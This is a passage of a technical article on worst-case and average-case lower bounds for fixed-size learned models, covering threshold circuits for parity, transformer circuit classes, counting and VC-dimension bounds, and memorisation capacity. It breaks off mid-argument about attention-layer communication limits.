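# Worst-case and average-case lower bounds for exact computation by fixed-size learned models

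## What does it mean for a fixed-size model to be right always, or almost always?

In the theory of computation, a lower bound is a proof that no machine of a given kind can do a task with less than a certain amount of some resource. Here the resource is size, measured in layers, gates or parameters. Most known lower bounds on size concern Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. Theorists proved the first strong ones in the 1980s. These bounds are relevant to learned models because a neural network that passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers can be treated mathematically as a circuit.

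A worst-case lower bound shows that every model below a given size is wrong on at least one input, while an average-case lower bound shows that every such model is wrong on at least a stated share of inputs drawn at random. Only an average-case bound guarantees that the errors will show up in an ordinary accuracy test, because under a worst-case bound a model may be wrong on just one input out of far more than anyone could test.

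### Tasks, models and two measures of error

A task is a function $f$ together with the set $X$ of inputs on which a model must compute it. For claims about averages, a task also needs a probability distribution $D$ over $X$, because the same function can be easy under one distribution and hard under another. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) likewise takes the pair of problem and distribution as its basic object. Everything below concerns tasks with exactly one correct answer for each input, so it covers multiplying two numbers but not summarising a letter well.

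The designer of a fixed-size model sets its number of layers, width, number of parameters and number of bits per stored number before the input arrives. A neural network that makes a single pass, running the input through its layers once, fits this definition. An ordinary sorting program does not, because it runs for longer on a longer list. A language model that writes intermediate text and reads it back (a chain of thought) makes one more pass for each token, or piece of text, that it writes, so limits on a single pass do not directly apply to it.

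Let $M(x)$ be the model's answer on input $x$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The two measures of error are

$$\mathrm{err}_{\max}(M) = \max_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[M(x) \neq f(x)]$$

$$\mathrm{err}_{D}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) \neq f(x)] = \Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) \neq f(x)].$$

The average-case error $\mathrm{err}_D$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The worst-case error $\mathrm{err}_{\max}$ of a deterministic model has no middle ground: it is 0 if the model is right on every allowed input, and 1 as soon as there is a single mistake. A model is exact when its worst-case error is 0. (For a model that picks its answers partly at random, the chance of a wrong answer on $x$ takes the place of the 0 or 1, and intermediate values become possible.)

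György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, write both quantities for general measures of loss and point out a simple link between them:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\max}(M) = \sup_{D}\ \mathrm{err}_{D}(M).$$

A model's worst-case error equals the highest average error it can have under any input distribution. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so no distribution can push the average error above the worst-case error, and a distribution that puts all its weight on the model's worst input reaches it. A model is therefore exact if and only if it has zero average error under every distribution. György and colleagues argue that anyone building a general-purpose reasoning system should aim for exactness, because the builder does not know which distribution future inputs will follow. This recommendation, unlike the mathematical result, is open to dispute.

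### The order of the quantifiers

Let $\mathcal{M}_s$ be the set of all models of size at most $s$. A worst-case lower bound has the form

$$\text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}_s \text{ there is an } x \in X \text{ with } M(x) \neq f(x),$$

and an average-case lower bound has the form

$$\text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}_s:\quad \Pr_{x \sim D}[M(x) \neq f(x)] \geq \varepsilon.$$

A worst-case lower bound guarantees that every small model gets at least one input $x$ wrong, but that input may depend on the model. In a yes/no task, small models cannot all be wrong on the same input, because they include a model that always answers yes and a model that always answers no, and one of these is right on any input. Many proofs give no practical way to find an input that a given model gets wrong.

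In the average-case statement, $D$ and $\varepsilon$ are fixed before the model is chosen, so they are the same for every small model. Different models can fail on different inputs, but the inputs each small model gets wrong must have total weight at least $\varepsilon$ under $D$.

An average-case bound with $\varepsilon$ above zero implies a worst-case bound, since a model that is wrong on some share of inputs is wrong on at least one. A worst-case bound implies very little about average-case error. If a model errs on one string of $n$ bits, its error under the uniform distribution is at least $2^{-n}$, which is about one in $10^{3010}$ for $n = 10{,}000$.

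Both statements also have versions for inputs of unlimited length. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a worst-case hard problem as one on which every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes, and an average-case hard problem as one on which every efficient algorithm makes mistakes with noticeably large probability. If every efficient algorithm makes at least one mistake, then every one makes infinitely many, because a programmer could repair any finite number of mistakes by adding a list of the right answers.

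On a yes/no task, a coin toss is right half the time, and a model that is right less often than that becomes more accurate than a coin toss if its answers are flipped. Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan (2018), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits*, therefore measure success by correlation, defined as $|2\Pr[M(x) = f(x)] - 1|$ for uniformly random $x$. A correlation of 1 means that the model is always right or always wrong, and a correlation of 0 means that it does no better than a coin toss.

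### Parity of 10,000 bits

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. It is the standard example in this area because flipping any one bit of any string changes the correct answer.

This example uses threshold circuits. A threshold gate multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a gate is the oldest form of artificial neuron. A threshold circuit of depth 2 has one layer of gates that read the input and a final gate that reads their outputs.

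The following circuit correctly computes the parity of every string of $n = 10{,}000$ bits. The first layer has 10,000 gates, numbered 1 to 10,000. Every weight in this layer is 1, and gate $t$ has threshold $t$, so it outputs 1 when the string contains at least $t$ ones. If a string contains exactly $k$ ones, gates 1 to $k$ output 1 and the rest output 0. The final gate gives weight $+1$ to the odd-numbered gates and $-1$ to the even-numbered ones. Its sum is $1 - 1 + 1 - \dots$ with $k$ terms, which is 1 if $k$ is odd and 0 if $k$ is even. The final gate has threshold 1, so it outputs 1 only when $k$ is odd. The circuit has 10,001 gates and about 100 million wires.

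Most of those gates are rarely needed. In a uniformly random string each bit is 1 with probability one half, so the number of ones averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2 = 50$. Suppose a designer keeps only the 400 gates with thresholds from 4,801 to 5,200. The alternating sum is still correct for any count from 4,800 to 5,200. Counts outside that range are more than four standard deviations from the mean and occur in only about 6 of every 100,000 random strings. For those strings the sum is 0 and the circuit outputs "even", which is correct about half the time, so the error rate is about 3 in 100,000.

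So the 401-gate circuit gives the same output as the 10,001-gate circuit on almost all inputs. Its average-case error is tiny, but its worst-case error is 1. Its mistakes are also easy to find, since a string with a single one in it is enough to cause an error.

The same circuit's average-case accuracy also depends on the input distribution. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, the count is around 6,000 with a standard deviation of 49. Practically every string then falls outside the window, so the circuit answers "even" and its accuracy drops to about 50%.

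Whether a cleverer depth-2 circuit could be exact with only 400 gates depends on which weights the gates may use. Chen and colleagues report a theorem of Paturi and Saks for whole-number weights that grow no faster than a power of $n$. With such weights, an exact depth-2 circuit for parity needs a number of gates proportional to $n$, up to logarithmic factors. *Slicing the hypercube is not easy* (Yehuda and Yehudayoff, 2021) gives the corresponding lower bound on wires, of order $n^2/\log^2 n$, for the same kind of weights. The counting circuit above is therefore close to the best possible in this class. But these bounds describe growth and leave the constants unspecified, so they don't give a definite minimum for 10,000 bits.

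A geometric argument does. Picture the $2^n$ strings as the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit. Each first-layer gate splits the corners in two with a flat cut, a hyperplane. Now take any edge. Its two ends have opposite parity. If both ends lay on the same side of every cut, the first layer would output the same bits for both, the later layers would have nothing to tell them apart by, and the circuit would give the same answer twice and be wrong once. So the first-layer gates of an exact parity circuit must between them cut every edge of the cube, however many layers come afterwards. How many cuts that takes is a problem from the 1970s, and what mathematicians can prove about it varies a great deal with the weights:

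| Weights allowed in the first layer | Gates an exact circuit needs there | At $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| no negative weights | at least $n$ | 10,000 |
| only $-1$ and $1$ | at least $n/2$ | 5,000 |
| whole numbers from $-C$ to $C$ | at least $n/(4C)$ | 2,500 for $C = 1$ |
| any real numbers | at least about $\sqrt{\pi n/2}$ | 126 |

The bound for whole numbers from $-C$ to $C$ comes from *Nondegenerate hyperplane covers of the hypercube* (Sauermann and Xu, 2025) and holds at every length $n$, not just sufficiently large ones. The counting circuit has only positive weights in its first layer, so by the bound in the row for non-negative weights, no exact circuit in that class has fewer first-layer gates. If 3 errors in 100,000 are acceptable, 400 first-layer gates are enough.

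With arbitrary real weights the picture is much murkier. The figure of 126 is simple division. Klein (2022), in *Slicing all Edges of an $n$-cube Requires $n^{2/3}$ Hyperplanes*, recalls that one hyperplane cuts at most $\lceil n/2\rceil\binom{n}{\lceil n/2\rceil}$ of the cube's $n2^{n-1}$ edges, and at $n = 10{,}000$ that is slightly less than one edge in 125. The strongest growth rate so far is in *Improved lower bound for hypercube edge slicing*, where Sauermann and Xu (2025) show that for sufficiently large $n$ the number of cuts exceeds

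$$\frac{n^{13/19}}{10^{11}\,\log^{32/19} n}.$$

At 10,000 bits this expression is far below 1, so it gives no useful bound there. For an upper bound, *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026) gives 8 hyperplanes that cut every edge of the 10-dimensional cube, beating a record that had stood since 1971. If we divide 10,000 bits into a thousand blocks of ten and use 8 cuts for each block, 8,000 cuts are enough to cut every edge. Cutting every edge is necessary for parity but not sufficient, so these cuts are not yet a parity circuit. They do show that the minimum number of cuts is lower than the plausible guess of $n$ when negative weights are allowed. Mathematicians conjecture that the minimum grows in proportion to $n$, but nobody has proved it.

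The average-case lower bound is tighter. Chen and colleagues prove, for threshold gates with any real weights, that a depth-2 circuit with $k$ gates has correlation at most of order $(k/\sqrt{n})^{1/2}$ with parity. A circuit with far fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ gates therefore does little better than random guessing. At this input length $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, and the circuit with 400 thresholds in the middle has four times that many, so it is within a constant factor of the smallest depth-2 circuit that is almost always right.

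Klein gives the same contrast in geometric terms. The gate with threshold $t$ cuts exactly the edges between strings with $t-1$ ones and strings with $t$ ones, and most edges of the cube lie in the middle layers. On the order of $\sqrt{n}$ gates therefore cut nearly every edge, and the exact circuit uses all its remaining gates to cut the small fraction of edges far from the middle.

### Why circuits stand in for neural networks

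A circuit's size counts all its gates, while its depth counts only the gates along the longest route that a signal can take through it. Depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another, so gates that work in parallel add to the size but not the depth.

Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input. In every layer, each token's list takes in a weighted mixture of the lists at other positions (attention) and then goes through a small fixed computation separately from the others. A longer input adds positions but not layers, so the network gets wider while its depth stays fixed, which is why He, Fan and colleagues (2026) call a single pass a shallow circuit in the preprint *Ceiling of a Task*.

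An exact comparison requires specifying how many bits each number inside the network has. The usual assumption is $O(\log n)$ bits, or at most a constant times the logarithm of the input length $n$. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves, layer by layer, that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate such transformers. The small computations inside a layer act on $c\log n$ bits at a time. These bits have only $n^c$ possible settings (taking logarithms to base 2), so a table of polynomial size can replace each computation. Gathering information from all positions amounts to adding $n$ numbers, which threshold gates can do closely enough in constant depth. For a transformer with $d$ layers, the whole circuit then has depth $3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)d$, which does not depend on $n$, where $d_\oplus$ is the depth of the adding circuit.

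*Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the placement in TC$^0$ to precision far beyond anything practical, so more bits do not help. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values and cannot hold a count that runs to 10,000. If the number of bits per value stays fixed as inputs grow, the transformer falls into a weaker class of circuits that cannot count. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies padded transformers, which get extra filler symbols after the input as room for parallel computation. At constant depth, they compute exactly the functions in AC$^0$ with constant precision, and exactly those in TC$^0$ with precision that grows like $\log n$ or faster. Neither the type of attention nor the width changes this, so long as each position has enough bits to tell it apart from the others.

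An actual model stores its numbers in a fixed format, often 16 bits, so strictly speaking its precision is constant. But a model with constant precision and constant width cannot give every position its own label once the input is long enough, so theorists find it more informative to let the precision grow slowly, as $O(\log n)$ bits for an input of length $n$. For example, 14 bits are enough to number 10,000 positions, and 20 bits are enough for a million. A lower bound proved for a transformer with $O(\log n)$ bits also holds for one with fewer bits, because extra precision can only help.

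### AC0, TC0 and NC1

Three classes of circuits come up throughout the subject. In each, the number of gates is at most polynomial in the input length $n$.

AC0 contains the functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate may read any number of inputs. Such circuits can add two binary numbers or check whether a fixed pattern occurs in a string. They cannot compute parity or majority (whether more than half the bits are ones). Chen and colleagues credit Ajtai; Furst, Saxe and Sipser; Yao; and Håstad with showing that constant-depth circuits of these gates need exponential size for both tasks. The section on how theorists prove that a model must fail on many inputs describes the proof method.

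TC0 circuits also have constant depth, but they add majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, so it can compute parity by the construction above. Multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC0, and the class might contain much more, since no one has proved otherwise.

NC1 drops the majority gates and allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow like $\log n$. Such a circuit can combine $n$ items in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on; for the parity of 10,000 bits this takes 14 rounds. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because a circuit of two-input gates can count $n$ bits in logarithmic depth and so replace each majority gate. NC1 also contains the word problem of the group $A_5$, which is to compute the product of a long sequence of even permutations of five objects. The limits of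 NC1 are mostly conjectural, and the usual candidate for a task outside it is evaluating an arbitrary circuit on a given input.

Whether TC0 differs from NC1 is an open problem. Most theorists believe that it does, and that the word problem of $A_5$ is in NC1 but not in TC0.

Because it is not known whether TC0 and NC1 differ, some claims about what transformers cannot compute are only conditional. With constantly many bits per number, a single pass is in AC0. Parity is not in AC0, so it is proved unconditionally that no such transformer computes parity at every input length. With $O(\log n)$ bits, a single pass is in TC0, which contains parity, so this argument no longer applies. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that proving a task lies outside TC0 would also prove that these transformers cannot do it. Nobody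 has such a proof for the tasks in NC1 that look hardest, so claims that these transformers cannot do them assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

### Why size comes first and input length second

All of these classes concern what happens as the input length $n$ grows, even when we apply them to a model that has already been built. This is because a lookup table can compute any yes/no function at a single input length. The table is a circuit of depth 2, with one AND gate for each string whose answer is yes and one OR gate on top. For the parity of 20 bits it needs 524,288 AND gates, which is few for current hardware, but for 10,000 bits it needs about $10^{3010}$. If the designer may choose the size after seeing the length, no task is impossible. "Constant depth" also means nothing at a single length, because every circuit has some depth. A real restriction has to fix the depth and the rate at which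 the size may grow, and then let $n$ increase.

Theorists therefore study families, with one circuit for each input length. A family can solve some problems that no algorithm can. Svete and colleagues give the example of reading a string of $N$ ones and deciding whether the $N$-th computer program, in some fixed list of all programs, ever halts. The answer is a single bit for each length, so the circuit for that length can have it built in. To exclude such cases, one can require that a single simple algorithm build every circuit in the family, a condition called uniformity. Lower bounds that hold without this condition are stronger, and the bound for parity against AC0 is one of them.

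He and colleagues, writing about transformers, define the ceiling of a task at depth $d$ and size $n^s$ as the best accuracy that any circuit within those limits reaches on the task's input distribution. The circuits may contain majority gates and use random bits. A task is hard in the worst case if no constant-depth family of polynomial size is right on every input. It is hard on average if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for every $d$ and $s$, the ceiling is at most $1 - \varepsilon$ once $n$ is large enough. If a task is hard only in the worst case, the ceiling can approach 1 as inputs get longer, and a single pass may then be right on all but a vanishing share of them.

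The bound applies only once $n$ is large enough, and how large may depend on $d$ and $s$. For a deeper model, the bound may start to apply only at greater lengths, and the theorem does not give the length at which a particular model with 80 layers starts to fail. A definite answer requires a bound with explicit constants, such as the $n/(4C)$ of Sauermann and Xu, and few known bounds have them.

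## How much smaller can a model be if some errors are allowed?

One lower bound does have explicit constants and holds for fixed-size models of any design. Its worst-case and average-case versions have nearly the same short proof, which compares the number of different models with the number of different functions. *Separating Circuits* (2021) credits the argument to Claude Shannon, who showed in 1949 that almost every Boolean function needs a huge circuit.

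### Counting models and functions

Suppose a designer has chosen an architecture whose parameters take up $B$ bits in total. Training can change only those bits, and there are $2^B$ ways to set them, so the architecture can compute at most $2^B$ different functions. A yes/no function on $N$ allowed inputs is a list of $N$ answers, and there are $2^N$ such lists. If the architecture can compute every one of them exactly, then $2^B \geq 2^N$, so

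$$B \geq N.$$

For strings of $n$ bits, $N = 2^n$. A model slightly smaller than $N$ bits fails on most functions. With $N - 20$ bits, the architecture can match at most one function in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

Now let the model be wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, where all inputs are equally likely and $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. One model is then good enough for many functions, namely all those that differ from its own on at most $\varepsilon N$ inputs. To count them, imagine $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$, where heads on toss $j$ means that the function differs from the model on input $j$. A sequence with $i$ heads has probability $\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$, which never increases as $i$ grows. Every sequence with at most $\varepsilon N$ heads therefore has probability at least

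$$\varepsilon^{\varepsilon N}(1-\varepsilon)^{(1-\varepsilon)N} = 2^{-N h(\varepsilon)}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon).$$

The function $h$ is the binary entropy function. Since these probabilities add up to at most 1, there are at most $2^{N h(\varepsilon)}$ such sequences, and one model is good enough for at most that many functions. All the models together cover at most $2^{B + N h(\varepsilon)}$ functions. To cover all $2^N$, they need

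$$B \geq N\,(1 - h(\varepsilon)).$$

This also extends to most functions, because each bit below the bound halves the share of functions that the models can cover.

The bound is almost tight. A table of $N$ random answers differs from a given function on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs with probability close to $2^{-N(1-h(\varepsilon))}$, so a collection of slightly more than $2^{N(1-h(\varepsilon))}$ random tables will almost surely contain a close match for every function. In principle, a model's parameters could encode the index of a table in that collection, though nobody could write the collection down.

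The same counting argument applies to tasks with $k$ possible answers. An exact model then needs $N\log_2 k$ bits. If errors are allowed, each wrong answer can be any of the $k-1$ others, so the bound becomes $N(\log_2 k - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(k-1))$.

| Share of errors allowed | Bits saved, yes/no answers | Bits saved, 1,024 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 1.8% |
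| 10% | 46.9% | 14.7% |
| 25% | 81.1% | 33.1% |
| 40% | 97.1% | 49.7% |

On a yes/no task with $N$ inputs, allowing errors on $\varepsilon N$ of them saves $N h(\varepsilon)$ bits. Adding a list of the inputs the model gets wrong makes it exact, but the list takes about $N h(\varepsilon)$ bits. For a random function, the approximate model and its list together are therefore about as large as an exact model.

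For a function without structure, a model that is always right therefore needs to be only slightly larger than one that is right 99% of the time. Parity has structure, and allowing 3 errors in 100,000 saves 96% of the gates in the counting circuit for the parity of 10,000 bits. The same allowance saves only 0.05% of the bits needed for a random function. If allowing rare errors makes a much smaller model possible, the task must have some structure.

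### Seven billion parameters against a random function

A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has $B = 1.12 \times 10^{11}$ bits. There are $2^{40}$, or about $1.10 \times 10^{12}$, strings of 40 bits, so the model has about 0.102 bits per input. The bound then gives $h(\varepsilon) \geq 1 - 0.102 = 0.898$, so $\varepsilon \geq 0.314$. For almost every yes/no function of 40 bits, every setting of the parameters is wrong on at least 31% of inputs.

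The unavoidable error rate rises quickly with input length. At 36 bits, a table of all the answers would fit into the parameters. For almost every function, the model must err on about 3% of inputs at 37 bits, 14% at 38 bits, 24% at 39 bits, and 49.4% at 50 bits, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

When a model has too little memory to store every answer, the obvious approach is to store as many as fit and guess the rest. With 40 bits, this model could store a tenth of the answers and would get half of the others wrong, for an error rate of 45%. The best possible scheme spreads its information over all the inputs and lowers the error rate to 31%.

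### From bits to gates

Shannon's result concerns gates, so the bit count has to be converted to a gate count. A description of a circuit of $s$ two-input gates must specify which of the 16 possible operations each gate performs and which two wires it reads. Since the numbering of the gates doesn't matter, this takes roughly $s\log_2 s$ bits when $s$ is large. Setting that equal to $2^n$ gives $s \approx 2^n/n$. *Separating Circuits* reports that all but a vanishing share of functions need about this many gates, and Lupanov proved in 1958 that about this many are enough for every function. For 40-bit inputs, that is roughly 27 billion gates.

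*Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (Kumar, 2025) shows that, for most functions, a circuit that is right on a share $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ of inputs needs on the order of $\gamma^2 2^n/\log(\gamma^2 2^n)$ gates. Andreev, Clementi and Rolim showed in 1997 that this many gates, plus a number proportional to $n$, are enough for any function. Storing some answers exactly and guessing the rest would take a number of gates that grows with $\gamma$ instead of $\gamma^2$, which is far more when $\gamma$ is small. In terms of bits, reaching 55% accuracy this way takes 10% of the full table, while the best method takes 0.7%.

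*Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* (2015) shows that, with high probability, no circuit of size $2^n/(8kn)$ computes a random function with $k$ possible answers correctly on more than a $2/k$ fraction of inputs. The proof follows the worst-case proof almost line by line.

### What counting cannot show

Counting proves that most functions are hard but doesn't identify any of them. Writing down a typical hard function of 40 bits takes $2^{40}$ bits, or 137 gigabytes. Any function that a person can define in a paragraph has a short description, so it may well be one of the few that a small model can compute. Parity and addition, for example, have very short programs. Counting bits therefore gives no reason to think a small model must fail at either. Lower bounds for specific functions need other methods, which the next section describes.

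The count also doesn't depend on how the model computes. It holds for any number of layers and any length of chain of thought, as long as the parameters and the input determine the answer. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) similarly concludes that transformers need on the order of $N$ parameters to memorise some sets of $N$ strings, with or without a chain of thought. But because this counting argument doesn't use depth, it cannot explain why a task might be too hard for a single pass and easy for a longer computation.

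### Bits per parameter in trained models

Few of the functions that people want to compute are random, but lists of facts are close to random. Nobody can work out one person's phone number from everyone else's, so a model that gives the number without looking it up must have stored it. Several groups have measured how much of this kind of information a trained model stores.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. They measured stored information as the number of bits saved by using the model to encode the training data. As they enlarged the dataset, the stored total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to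 32 bits raised the average by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best parameters.

Other measurements are lower. According to Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies and found about 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) reports that the 2-bit figure still holds when the parameters are rounded to 8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds 2 bits per parameter in a small set of extra parameters trained on top of an existing language model, but notes that the true capacity may be higher. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers trained on random labels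 held only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The result depends on the data and the training, so the range of 2 to 4 bits in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) is a rule of thumb.

The 7-billion-parameter model is 350 times larger than the largest model Morris and colleagues used to measure 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure still holds at this size, the model has 25 billion usable bits instead of 112 billion, and its minimum error on a random function of 40 bits rises from 31% to 41%. Those 25 billion bits could hold 2.5 billion facts if each fact has 1,024 equally likely answers and the model stores nothing else. Accepting wrong answers on 1% of the facts would let the model store only about 2% more facts.

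Basareh and colleagues dispute the assumption that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In their unreviewed preprint, they trained one-layer transformers on between 45 and 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The minimum width needed to learn every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the earlier, less favourable results to short training and poorly tuned settings. The result is consistent with the counting bound because it excludes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every entity and relation and grows with the number of facts. The whole model must grow faster than logarithmically, since $N$ independent random facts contain at least on the order of $N$ bits.

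The bound has to count bits, because the number of parameters alone does not limit what a model can store. Kajitsuka and Sato proved, in a theorem that Basareh and colleagues also discuss, that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough for a transformer to memorise $N$ facts. This is consistent with the bound because the parameters can have many digits. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) describes a similar construction for simpler networks, with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters (plus a term for the length of the input) of up to about $\sqrt{N}$ bits each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million facts would take a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each.

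The count changes when almost all the answers are the same. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that classifies statements as stored facts or not, when facts make up a vanishing share of all plausible statements. If the model must recognise every fact but may accept a share $\varepsilon$ of false statements, it needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for a false-acceptance rate of 1% and 19.9 bits for one in a million, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. The gap in size between exact and nearly exact models can therefore be large even for random facts, because rejecting every statement already gives the right answer for most of them. Guo and Li conclude that a model short of memory minimises the usual training loss by assigning high confidence to all the facts and to some false statements.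 They suggest this explains why language models state falsehoods with confidence.

### When the parameters are real numbers

Theorists often let parameters be real numbers with unlimited digits. The number of possible models is then infinite, and $2^B$ has no meaning. The usual replacement for $B$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. An architecture shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some setting of the parameters produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the architecture shatters. For example, a threshold gate that reads two real numbers divides the plane with a straight line. It can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen, so its VC dimension is 3.

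If the VC dimension $V$ is less than $N$, some function on the $N$ inputs is out of reach. The average-case bound needs one more fact, the Sauer–Shelah lemma: an architecture can label $N$ inputs in at most as many ways as there are subsets of them with $V$ or fewer members. By the coin-tossing argument above, this is at most $2^{N h(V/N)}$ when $V \leq N/2$. So $N h(V/N)$ takes the place of $B$, and an architecture in this range that comes within $\varepsilon$ of every function must satisfy

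$$h(V/N) + h(\varepsilon) \geq 1.$$

For 1% error, $V$ has to be at least about a third of $N$.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) determines the VC dimension almost exactly for transformers with hard attention, in which each position attends only to the positions with the highest score. With $L$ layers, $W$ real-valued parameters and inputs of length $T$, the VC dimension is at most of order $LW\log(TW)$, and some architectures reach order $LW\log(TW/L)$. The proof of the upper bound divides the parameter space into regions within which every comparison inside the network has the same result and the output is a polynomial in the parameters. A theorem from the 1960s then limits how many patterns of answers such polynomials can produce.

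The result allows for far more capacity than counting the bits in 16-bit parameters does. Yang and colleagues leave the constant unspecified, but if it were 1, the bound on the VC dimension of a model with 7 billion parameters in 32 layers would be about 8.5 trillion for 40-bit inputs. That is nearly eight times the number of such inputs, so the bound would not rule out a model that can compute any function of 40 bits exactly. It would rule out such a model for inputs a few bits longer, because the number of inputs doubles with each added bit while the bound hardly changes.

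Actual transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight and involves exponentials. The method of Yang and colleagues does not cover it. In an unreviewed preprint, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that the VC dimension of these transformers is at most of order $n^4$ for inputs of length $n$, with a constant that depends on the architecture. Their best lower bound is of order $n$. Since the set of all functions on $n$ bits has VC dimension $2^n$, no transformer of fixed size can compute all of them at every length, even if its parameters have unlimited precision and differ for each length. Combined with the inequality above, their upper bound also implies that on most functions the error of such a transformer approaches one half as inputs get longer.

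Dooley and colleagues do name a task that such transformers cannot perform. The task is to report one binary digit of a real number between 0 and 1 given in the input. If the position of that digit grows faster than $n^4$, every transformer of fixed size fails once $n$ is large enough. For inputs written in a fixed set of symbols, their method can show that a class of functions includes some that these transformers cannot compute, but not which ones. Symmetric functions depend only on how many times each symbol occurs in the input. With six symbols, their VC dimension grows like $n^5$, faster than $n^4$, so some of them cannot be computed by any transformer of fixed size. With two symbols, a transformer can compute every symmetric function, including parity, if the numbers that mark the positions may change with the function and the input length.

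Their proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds. They argue that trained models do not depend on rounding to compute, because rounding a model's parameters more coarsely usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. For a model stored in a finite number of bits, the original count applies however the hardware rounds.

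## How is it proved that a fixed-size model must fail on some input?

To prove that a model fails at a particular task, such as parity or a two-step lookup, theorists have to use some property of how the model computes, because counting bits is not enough. They have used two properties of transformers. An attention layer carries only a limited number of bits from one part of the input to another. And if each part of the attention mechanism reads only one position, a few well-chosen input symbols can make the model ignore most of the others. Neither property suffices for larger and more realistic models, and the known proofs for those assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. All of these proofs conclude that the model is wrong on at least one input, but they give very different amounts of information about that input.

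### How much one layer can pass on

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of many people ("the mother of John is Helen"), then lists professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. This task is an example of function composition, which means computing $f(g(x))$ from tables for two functions $g$ and $f$ and a starting point $x$. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot do this once the tables are long enough. In the paper's version, both tables have $n$ entries, and each entry can take any of $n$ values.

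An attention layer consists of $H$ attention heads that work side by side. To update the token at position $t$, here the word "John" in the question, a head gives every position $j$ a score $s_{tj}$ that depends only on the tokens at $t$ and $j$. It then computes the weighted average

$$y_t = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{tj}}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{tj}}},$$

where $v_j$ is a list of $d$ numbers that the head derives from token $j$. A final function turns the $H$ averages into the answer.

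The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye holds the sentences about $f$, Grace holds the sentences about $g$, and Xavier holds the question. Xavier has to find the answer. Faye and Grace both know $x$ and may send him messages, but they may not talk to each other. Since each of the two sums above can be added up in parts, every head's output has the form

$$y_t = \frac{F + G + X}{F' + G' + X'},$$

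where $F$ and $F'$ come from Faye's tokens alone, $G$ and $G'$ from Grace's, and $X$ and $X'$ from Xavier's. $F$ consists of $d$ numbers and $F'$ is one more. At $p$ bits per number, Faye sends $(d+1)p$ bits for each head and $H(d+1)p$ bits in total. Grace sends her parts too, and Xavier adds everything up, divides, and applies the final function. He can therefore answer correctly every question that the layer answers correctly.

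Faye's message cannot depend on $g(x)$, however. Her scores come from comparing her tokens with the word "John", because the layer has not yet found out that John's mother is Helen. Her one message has to serve whichever entry of $f$ turns out to matter. There are $n^n$ possible tables $f$ and only $2^{H(d+1)p}$ possible messages, so if

$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

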